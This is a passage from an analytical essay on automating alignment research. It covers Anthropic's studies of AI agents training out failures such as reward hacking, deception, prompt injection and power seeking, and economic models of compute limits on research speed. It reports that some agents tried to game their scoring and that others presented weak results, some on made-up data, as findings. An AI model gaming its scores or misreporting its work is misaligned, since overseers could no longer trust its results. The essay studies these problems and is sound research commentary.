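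The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 exaggerates the agents' advantage. Two people working eight hours a day put in 112 hours in a week, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also adjusting old methods, while the agents could invent new ones. And because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, they were in effect choosing methods by how well they scored on the test questions, so some of the 0.97 probably reflects a good fit to those particular questions.

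### From small models to a production model

Wen and colleagues checked for this by testing two of the agents' methods on new kinds of task, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. This second method relied heavily on the strong model's judgements before training, which were much poorer for code.

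The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, calls this method the agents' most effective, but the full report gives its earlier score as 0.78. So the trial apparently did not include the method that scored 0.97.

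Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's judgements properly, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them. They also say that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. Human researchers' ideas often fail to carry over to larger models too. A single trial is weak evidence of how often the agents' ideas would carry over, but a high score on small models does not guarantee progress on the models that companies release.

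### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered ten kinds of misbehaviour instead of one research problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner looked for ways to train these out of small models that anyone can download. The paper's title is narrower than the original, which included the phrase "can reliably mitigate alignment failures".

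For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose an idea and wrote it up as a short paper. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The rounds continued until the scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours. The rules barred agents from using their own answers or a stronger model's as training data, so they could not just teach the small model to imitate Claude.

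The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For each benchmark, they calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score had been closed by training. They combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 43 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 63 percent. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark would score zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

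For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas, but the people who proposed them could not revise them after seeing the results.

The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. The table uses the results Chen and colleagues reported for each failure.

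| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
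| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it should not | 57% | None | – |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | None | – |
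| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | None | – |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

Some of these contests were easy to win because every human idea on reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and the only one on power seeking did not pass the check for damage to other abilities. On the other four failures, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to win.

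Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the agents could learn from their failures and the people could not. The team tested about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, an average of at least three an hour, so it had probably made 20 or more attempts before it passed the best human idea. The agents' final score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so luck probably contributed to it. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human ideas closed 20 percent on average. But the agents' method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea, according to Anthropic.

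The agents' methods also worked beyond the tests whose scores the agents were trying to raise. For each of the ten failures, the top method raised the small model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Most of the models also behaved better under Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour by talking to a model.

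This success depended on having several good benchmarks. When one team had only a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap there. On two other benchmarks, the method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12 percent on the other. The human researchers had therefore done an important part of the work before the agents started, by choosing varied tests. In both studies, some agents also tried to game the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

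### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Leike's plan for automated alignment requires AI researchers to help align their more capable successors. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not change the training method.

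In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of examples. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training. That set contained about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic says made it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure.

This does not show that 2,400 examples could replace the full procedure. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65 percent, while Anthropic's training has to address much more than ten failures. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some training relevant to alignment. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive if a company then trained the model extensively on other tasks, as it might well want to do.

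Still, the result is more encouraging than the earlier trial on Claude Sonnet 4. In April, the researchers applied a method that agents had found on small models to a large one. In August, the agent searched on the large model itself, so it could see what worked there. This takes more computing power, but it doesn't rely on a method for small models carrying over to large ones.

### The same researcher in different surroundings

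Experimenters can easily change AI agents' surroundings while keeping the agents exactly the same, which is hard to do with human scientists. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment several times with the same model in different surroundings.

Five agents closed 23.3 percent of the gap with the shared forum and 17.1 percent without it, when none could see the others' results. In another pair of runs, both without internet access, agents closed 29.4 percent with the literature review and 20.7 percent without it. Removing either the forum or the review therefore lowered the team's score by between a quarter and a third.

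These results come from single runs, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating the same set-up could change the score by more than the differences between these figures. Agents with the review but no internet also did better than agents with both, which suggests a lot of noise, since it is hard to see why losing the internet would help.

In their April work, Wen and colleagues noticed that how the agents were organised also mattered. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and training. Without one, they ran quick, small experiments to check an assumption before starting a full training run. They also did better with all of their colleagues' findings stored in their own workspaces than with a search tool, perhaps because they came across useful results they would not have known to look for. The team drew these lessons from trial runs while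 building the system, and did not test them at full scale.

So there is some evidence that an AI researcher's output, like a human's, depends on its surroundings. A company could copy the forum and notes along with the model, but copying the literature review would not add to the research it summarizes.

### Did it help to start in different places?

Wen and colleagues also ran nine copies without giving them separate starting directions. These copies quickly settled on a few similar approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Their best PGR was a little below 0.7, almost three times the human baseline of 0.23 but far short of the 0.97 that copies of the same model reached with separate starting directions.

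The August study seems to contradict this. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks, seven teams received no human idea, seven shared one, and seven received a different one for each of their five agents. Giving each agent its own idea did not help. The teams with no human idea did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error.

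The researchers tracked the variety of each team's proposals with a measure called Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of recent proposals that used approach *i*. A team with an entropy of *H* is as varied as one that divides its proposals equally among 2ᴴ approaches. The teams with five different ideas started at 1.9, equivalent to about 3.7 approaches, and the teams with one shared idea started at 1.5, or about 2.8. Within about 20 proposals, that advantage had disappeared. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were near 0.4, equivalent to 1.3 approaches out of a possible eight.

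How long the agents' work stayed varied may explain much of the disagreement between the studies. In April, separate directions kept the copies working differently, while in August the agents soon converged whatever they had started with. The August test therefore shows that brief variety at the start does little good, but it cannot show what lasting variety would have done.

The two teams also guided their agents differently. The April agents received vague directions, while the August agents received a complete proposal that they had to implement faithfully before trying anything else. Wen and colleagues had already found that agents did much worse with a list of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, than with vague directions.

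The problems also differed. For a well-known failure such as sycophancy, the literature already contained a promising method, and 98 percent of the agents' proposals built on it. On power seeking, 95 percent used one family of methods. Converging does little harm if the obvious approach is a good one. Weak-to-strong supervision had no such approach, since the best of the four earlier methods recovered less than a quarter of the gap. The April result may also be partly due to chance, because it seems to rest on one team of each kind.

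Chen and colleagues report that the breadth of a team's ideas did not predict its performance, because the variety of ideas stayed level or fell slightly while the best score kept rising. This is weak evidence, since the best score so far can never fall. They also found that a run reached about 80 percent of its final score in its first quarter, when the agents were still exploring, but early gains are usually the easiest in any search.

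In a better test, the researchers forced the agents to be original by doing two extra runs that allowed only proposals a judging model found surprising. On power seeking, the winning method matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and was far safer in the Petri audit. On sycophancy, it did better on the benchmarks but worse in the audit. So the agents' usual approach sometimes kept them from finding a better one, though originality didn't guarantee success.

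Mixing models from different companies might not solve the problem. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that within a research area, AI-generated ideas were more alike than human papers, even when the ideas came from different models or agent software. Identical copies therefore look most useful for improving an approach that already works. If no approach works yet, somebody may have to assign the copies different approaches and make sure they stick to them.

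### Can enough experiments replace research taste?

Anthropic drew a bolder conclusion from the April study, that the number of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. If agents can run experiments very cheaply, they may stumble on the findings that a researcher with excellent judgement would have aimed for. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, and question whether such problems need taste at all, or only a diverse set of attempts.

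If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose a researcher with excellent taste picks a winning idea one time in five, and an agent without such taste picks one one time in fifty. The researcher needs 14 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and the agent needs 149. The August teams made about as many attempts in two days as the agent would need. If this holds generally, it weakens the case for copying stars in particular, because a company would need only competent agents and cheap tests.

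But the tests have to be quick and use little compute. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip, while some failures may appear only after a model has been working for days. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents can run the most promising ones first. Predicting this is a form of research taste, so they evidently expect taste to matter more as experiments take more time and compute.

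The agents also relied a good deal on human taste. People chose the problems, wrote the April list of starting directions and selected the August benchmarks. The August agents improved published methods that came from earlier researchers' judgement. Copies also tend to have similar ideas, so 149 attempts by copies count for less than 149 independent ones.

Making more attempts also brought smaller gains on Petri than on the benchmarks. On Petri's scale, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 8.7 for prompt injection. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings lowered this to 2.5, and the winning method lowered it only slightly further, to 2.1. On deception, the winning method did no better than the mid-ranked one, scoring 5.7 against 5.4. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the gains level off or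 only slow down. In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week trying to fix ten kinds of failure at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best method after about three and a half days, and their next 112 attempts produced nothing better.

An independent study gives a stronger reason to doubt that quantity can replace taste everywhere. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as in the August experiment, the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each paper, the agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers judged both papers clear rejections.

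Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so lack of resources was not the main problem. The agents tested their hypotheses on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. These are failures of taste, and more experiments of the same kind would not have fixed them.

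The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same problems. Newer models may well do better, but the contrast between the two uses of Opus 4.8 suggests that its success in the alignment experiments depended a lot on having a score to improve.

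### Copies of whom, and how many?

The experiments support one important part of the copying argument, which is that a copy can have the skills a researcher needs, at least for problems that can be scored automatically. They do not show that the copies matched a star. The human baselines were two people who spent a week adjusting old methods and 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in the field, which are reasonable standards for competent work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies may have the incentives, resources and time to develop stronger ideas. Neither study tested whether a few such researchers account for most progress in alignment, or whether their success comes from ability or position.

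The evidence that further copies add new work is mixed, because the agents clearly built on each other's results but also crowded into the same approaches. Neither study compared teams of different sizes on the same problem. The nine April agents worked a combined 800 hours, which would take one agent 33 days, but nobody ran a single agent for that long. Without that comparison, it's impossible to tell how much of the progress came from having nine copies and how much from the total hours worked. It's also impossible to predict from these results what nine thousand copies would do.

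The studies were not designed to test whether the other inputs to research would grow as fast as the number of copies. The researchers deliberately chose problems that needed little computing power and that a program could score. As of early December 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated either experiment, although both teams have released their code.

The experiments much more strongly support the weaker claim that AI can speed up some alignment research. In the August study, running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips for training, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those prices, agents would be worth using on problems like these even if each did far less per hour than a person.

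## Would computing power and time hold the copies back?

The automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour on one chip. Many AI experiments are thousands of times larger, and a company that multiplies its researchers does not automatically get more chips to test their ideas. The fifth step of the copying argument assumes that the other inputs keep pace with the copies. If computing power does not keep pace, the value of the copies depends on how far better thinking can replace experiments.

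### A formula for researchers and chips

Economists often describe production from two inputs with this formula:

output = [a × Lᵖ + (1 − a) × Kᵖ]^(1/p).

Here output is the pace of research, *L* is the amount of research labour (human or AI) and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. All three are set to 1 at today's levels. The weight of labour, *a*, is between 0 and 1. If *a* is 0.5, 1 percent more labour would raise output by about half a percent from today's levels.

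The remaining number, *p*, determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − *p*). At an elasticity of 0, each researcher needs a fixed number of chips, so adding researchers achieves nothing without adding chips. At a high elasticity, thought can replace most experiments, so a researcher who studies old results closely might need to run one new experiment instead of ten.

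Suppose a company gets 900 times as much labour but no more chips for experiments, and *a* is 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.8, *p* is −0.25, and 900 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.18. The average of 0.18 and 1 is 0.59, and 0.59 to the power of −4 is about 8, so research goes about 8 times faster. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes *L*ᵃ × *K*¹⁻ᵃ, and research goes √900, or 30, times faster.

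| Elasticity | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace if the copies also take half of the experiments' chips | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 30 | 21 | No limit |

When the elasticity is below 1, adding labour cannot raise output above a certain ceiling. As *L* grows, the labour term shrinks towards zero, leaving only (1 − *a*)^(1/*p*).

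The third column of the table matters because copies run on chips too. If a company takes half of its experimental chips to run them, it loses much of the gain, or all of it at an elasticity of 0.5. Companies are already making this trade-off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

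People can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the opposite ceiling, for a company with unlimited computing power but a fixed amount of human labour *L*. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, research capacity never exceeds

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)).

If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times what the people could do alone. As σ approaches 0, the ceiling falls to 10 times, the limit given by Amdahl's law.

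### What five AI researchers expected

The factor of 900 comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each person at their company was replaced by 30 digital copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast. In this scenario, the computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra chips to run the copies.

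The researchers first took a real project of theirs that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much sooner the copies would have finished it. Then they estimated how quickly the copies could achieve what would normally take three, ten or thirty years. They guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. If *a* is 0.5 in the formula, a factor of 2 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5, and a factor of 20 to about 0.93.

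Most of them said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments at their company were already queuing for chips, so more labour would not make an enormous difference.

The researchers did expect the copies to get more out of each experiment, because they could watch every run constantly, stop the hopeless ones early and catch subtle mistakes. One researcher, who counted experiments that answer misguided questions as mistakes, thought that avoiding all mistakes would save a great deal. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, so choosing better ones could help a lot. But a third pointed out that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get.

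Small experiments would gain the most, because writing the code often costs more than running it. But they can miss methods that work only at scale. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A thousand copies who could experiment only on GPT-2 might have rejected one of the most widely used alignment methods.

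The interviewers spoke to only five people, all of whom they already knew, and Forethought thinks these five represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews took place in early 2024, before AI agents could do much research, and were about capabilities rather than alignment. Still, even this group expected 900 times the labour to bring at most a 20-fold gain.

### What economists have measured

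An estimate from American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this would limit AI progress to about 6 times its present pace, however many AI researchers a company ran. Across the economy, estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit anywhere between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

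The same analysis gives several reasons to distrust these figures for AI research. Economists typically measure the elasticity when the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, not a thousand. Most also look at only a short period, and longer-run estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses need time to find production methods that suit the new ratio. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers may have nothing for the extra ones to do this year but could reorganise around them by the next, whereas fast-thinking copies might reorganise research within weeks.

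AI research also has options that a washing-machine factory lacks. For instance, researchers can make training more efficient and so run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1. With 900 times the labour and *a* at 0.5, that range gives a speedup of 10 to 30 times. The ceiling would not matter much until labour had grown about 100,000-fold.

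Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company responded when computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company spends its money sensibly, then

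ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where *K* is computing power for research, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of computing power and σ is the elasticity. A σ of 2 means that when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, the company raises its computing power per employee by 2 percent.

The first version of the model gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace computing power and that computing power sets no ceiling on progress. The second version gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make extra labour useless without more computing power.

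The first version counts raw computing power. Its price fell sharply while wages rose, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as we would expect if it could easily replace staff. The second version counts near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the company's largest training runs. As the largest models grew, the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies kept spending more on these experiments anyway, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

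The right count depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Forethought objects that the number of near-frontier experiments there was enough computing power to run fell considerably over the previous decade, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is a fair point, but the number of researchers grew enormously over the same period, which may have made up for the loss.

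The data cannot show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no better figures, so they assumed that every company's research computing power was one third of its training computing power in every year. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can hardly show what happens when that number changes. They warn that their second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The one-third figure comes from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. According to a later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing power that year for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of released models.

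The first estimate is not very stable either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies a ceiling, unlike 2.58. With *a* at 0.5, that ceiling would be over 300, so it would hardly affect a company with a few hundred times its present labour.

Whitfill and Wu both helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that the best way to get better evidence would be an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. Using AI labour would make this cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. No company seems to have published such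 an experiment, although several could run one within weeks.

### Slow corporations

Without good data, some forecasters rely on a thought experiment about three companies. Each has the same computing power, about 10 million chips for a year, but a different amount of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Skill | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | As good as the world's 100 best |
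| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total labour, in researcher-years | 15 | 4,000 | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. A year feels like 50 years to them, so their chips seem 50 times slower.

Most people expect SlowCorp, which has much less labour, to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. Proponents of the thought experiment argue that much more labour should likewise make a company much faster, unless today's companies happen to have about as much labour as they can use.

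This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because being sure that SlowCorp would fail is no reason to think AutomatedCorp would succeed. Suppose we apply the formula to the three companies, ignoring the differences in skill and keeping *a* at 0.5. At an elasticity of 1, SlowCorp achieves about one sixteenth as much as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp achieves 50 times as much as NormalCorp. At 0.8, SlowCorp achieves one fortieth as much and AutomatedCorp 9 times as much. At 0.5, SlowCorp achieves one 130th as much and AutomatedCorp twice as much. So the more research depends on having both inputs, the worse SlowCorp does and the less AutomatedCorp gains.

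The proponents' best reply is that today's balance between computing power and labour is unlikely to be special. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and researchers never obviously ran out of uses for more labour. Companies also can't easily hire much better or faster researchers, so they may have less labour than they would like. Critics answer that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, and that the number of these has not grown ten-million-fold.

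The comparison also depends on what researchers are used to. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, more than anyone today would know how to use. If AI had developed under those conditions from the start, researchers would have automated much of the routine work years ago, and SlowCorp might do reasonably well. AutomatedCorp would have the opposite problem, because its 200,000 researchers would inherit methods designed for a company with plenty of chips and few people.

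SlowCorp struggles partly because large training runs take longer than a week, which has nothing to do with labour. To remove this problem, the proponents ask people to imagine that SlowCorp has 10 million chips that each run 50 times as fast, but few people have any intuition about such a company. The thought experiment is useful for finding out what someone believes about research, but it can't replace a measurement.

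### Has AI sped up AI research?

Leading companies now use AI for much of their research, so their results should show some effect. The evidence from late 2026 seems contradictory, mainly because the reports measure different things.

In October, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company based this conclusion on an internal index of its models' capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

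A month later, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, in an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems, not systems that work alone.

Both statements could be true. In most industries, a steady rate of improvement takes more and more research effort, because people find the easy ideas first. AI help might therefore have kept Google's index rising at its usual rate. Releases could also become more frequent without the index rising faster, if each one brought a smaller improvement. But the October statement is based on a measurement, while the November one is an executive's opinion about causes.

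The strongest evidence for a speed-up comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

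Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the report's conclusions.

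*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR was confident that growth in training computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to more of it over the next year. If so, AI labour has already made a large difference, and limits on computing power have not yet stopped that difference from growing.

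Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of this is due to AI. He distinguishes the computing power for training a new model from the computing power for testing ideas beforehand. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to buy more chips for their experiments too. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

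software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

Here the elasticity is 1 and *a* is 0.55. To double its progress without more chips for experiments, a company would need 3.5 times as much labour. If it also doubled those chips, twice the labour would be enough. After allowing for growth in chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. His adjustment depends on what Anthropic would have had reason to do, but it shows that observers can easily credit AI labour alone with gains that came from labour and chips together.

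The difference matters for Anthropic's safety rules. They define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if the cause is plausibly AI and not growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon reach this threshold. Cotra (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

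Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labour or computing power. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In an Anthropic survey from spring 2026, staff estimated that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is less than the 15 percent required.

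So in September they concluded that the feedback was still too weak, especially because the staff had probably overestimated their gains. They added that the return on each point was probably rising. METR's results, published two months later, suggest that the gap may be closing.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR report from November, covers what publicly available models can do, not how fast any company is progressing. METR gave the models long research-related tasks, some without clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the models kept improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical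 arguments. Designing evaluations and judging arguments are both a large part of alignment research, so alignment may be speeding up less than the general figures suggest.

A doubling is a large effect, and it came less than two years after capable coding agents arrived. But none of these reports measures progress on alignment.

### Does alignment need as much computing power?

Alignment research varies more than most fields in how much computing power it needs. A theorist trying to define what it means for an AI system to be honest needs almost none, apart from the chips the theorist runs on if it is an AI. Testing whether a frontier model hides its goals after months of training takes a great many chips.

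With the formula's elasticity still at 0.8, multiplying labour by 900 makes research about 200 times faster if labour has a weight of 0.9, as it might in theoretical work. If labour has a weight of 0.1, as it might in tests on frontier models, research goes only 1.4 times faster, and even unlimited labour would make it 1.5 times faster.

Suppose alignment needs both theory and tests, and each takes half of the total time today. The whole project would then go about 2.8 times faster. The theory would be finished almost at once, so nearly all of the remaining time would go on tests. The even split is only an illustration, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers. Copies can greatly speed up the part of alignment that needs few chips without removing the delay from the part that needs many chips.

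A good deal of alignment work needs relatively little computing power. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that fine-tuning (adjusting a model that has already been trained) uses a small fraction of a company's computing power and that a shortage of talent limits it more than a lack of chips. Many alignment methods are forms of fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 5 could test dozens of sets of training examples on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so some experiments on large models use little enough computing power to be repeated.

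When experiments use small models, running the copies can cost more than running the experiments. In Anthropic's August study, a team of five agents tested about three methods an hour, using about one and a half chips. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, each agent's experiments cost about 90 cents an hour, while the agent itself costs roughly $4 an hour to run. The largest AI companies could easily afford ten thousand such agents, which would cost about $350 million a year to run and need about 3,000 chips for their experiments.

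Computing power would limit the number of tests that involve training a frontier model. Suppose each test takes 1 percent of a company's chips for a month. The company could run only 1,200 a year, even if it did nothing else. If alignment received 5 percent of the chips, its researchers could run 60 a year, whether there were a hundred of them or a million. The copies would still be useful, because they could spend years of thought on choosing the best 60. But if they needed 600 results to be confident in a method, they would have to wait ten years or get more chips.

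The number of chips in the world is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so any limit that chips place on the pace of research would rise at a similar rate. That helps with experiments of a fixed size, but it may not help with tests on frontier models, because the computing power used to train the largest models has been growing 4- to 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the number of frontier-sized tests that the world's chips could support would fall by roughly a quarter each year.

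Some tests also take time that extra or faster copies cannot shorten. If researchers need to know whether a model stays honest through three months of further training, copies that think 30 times as fast would experience the wait as seven and a half years. They could use it for theory or other experiments, but not for work that depends on the result. A company can give such tests more time to finish by postponing its next model.

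### How much computing power does safety work get?

Few public figures exist on this. The best known is still from 2023, when OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the company's computing power. The team struggled to get the chips it needed.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because the promise covered only the computing power the company had in 2023. If OpenAI's supply of chips had since grown as fast as the world's, it would have been about 36 times as large three years later, and the promised fifth would have been less than 0.6 percent of the total.

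That share matters more as the number of copies grows. In the example with 900 times the labour and an elasticity of 0.8, doubling the number of copies again would speed up research by only about 10 percent, while doubling the chips for experiments would speed it up by 78 percent. A company in that position could do more for alignment by moving chips from capabilities research to alignment experiments than by running more copies of its best alignment researcher.

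## Who can check the work, and what else does alignment research need?

A company with enough chips to run every experiment its copies proposed would still need to judge what the results meant. Some of those judgements are hard for anyone to check.

A research task is crisp if it has clear criteria for success, so that experts reliably agree on whether someone has done it properly. Writing the code for an experiment that tests whether a model lies is fairly crisp, because other people can run the code and see whether it works. A task is fuzzy if it lacks such criteria and competent experts may disagree. Deciding what that experiment implies about a much more capable model is fuzzy.

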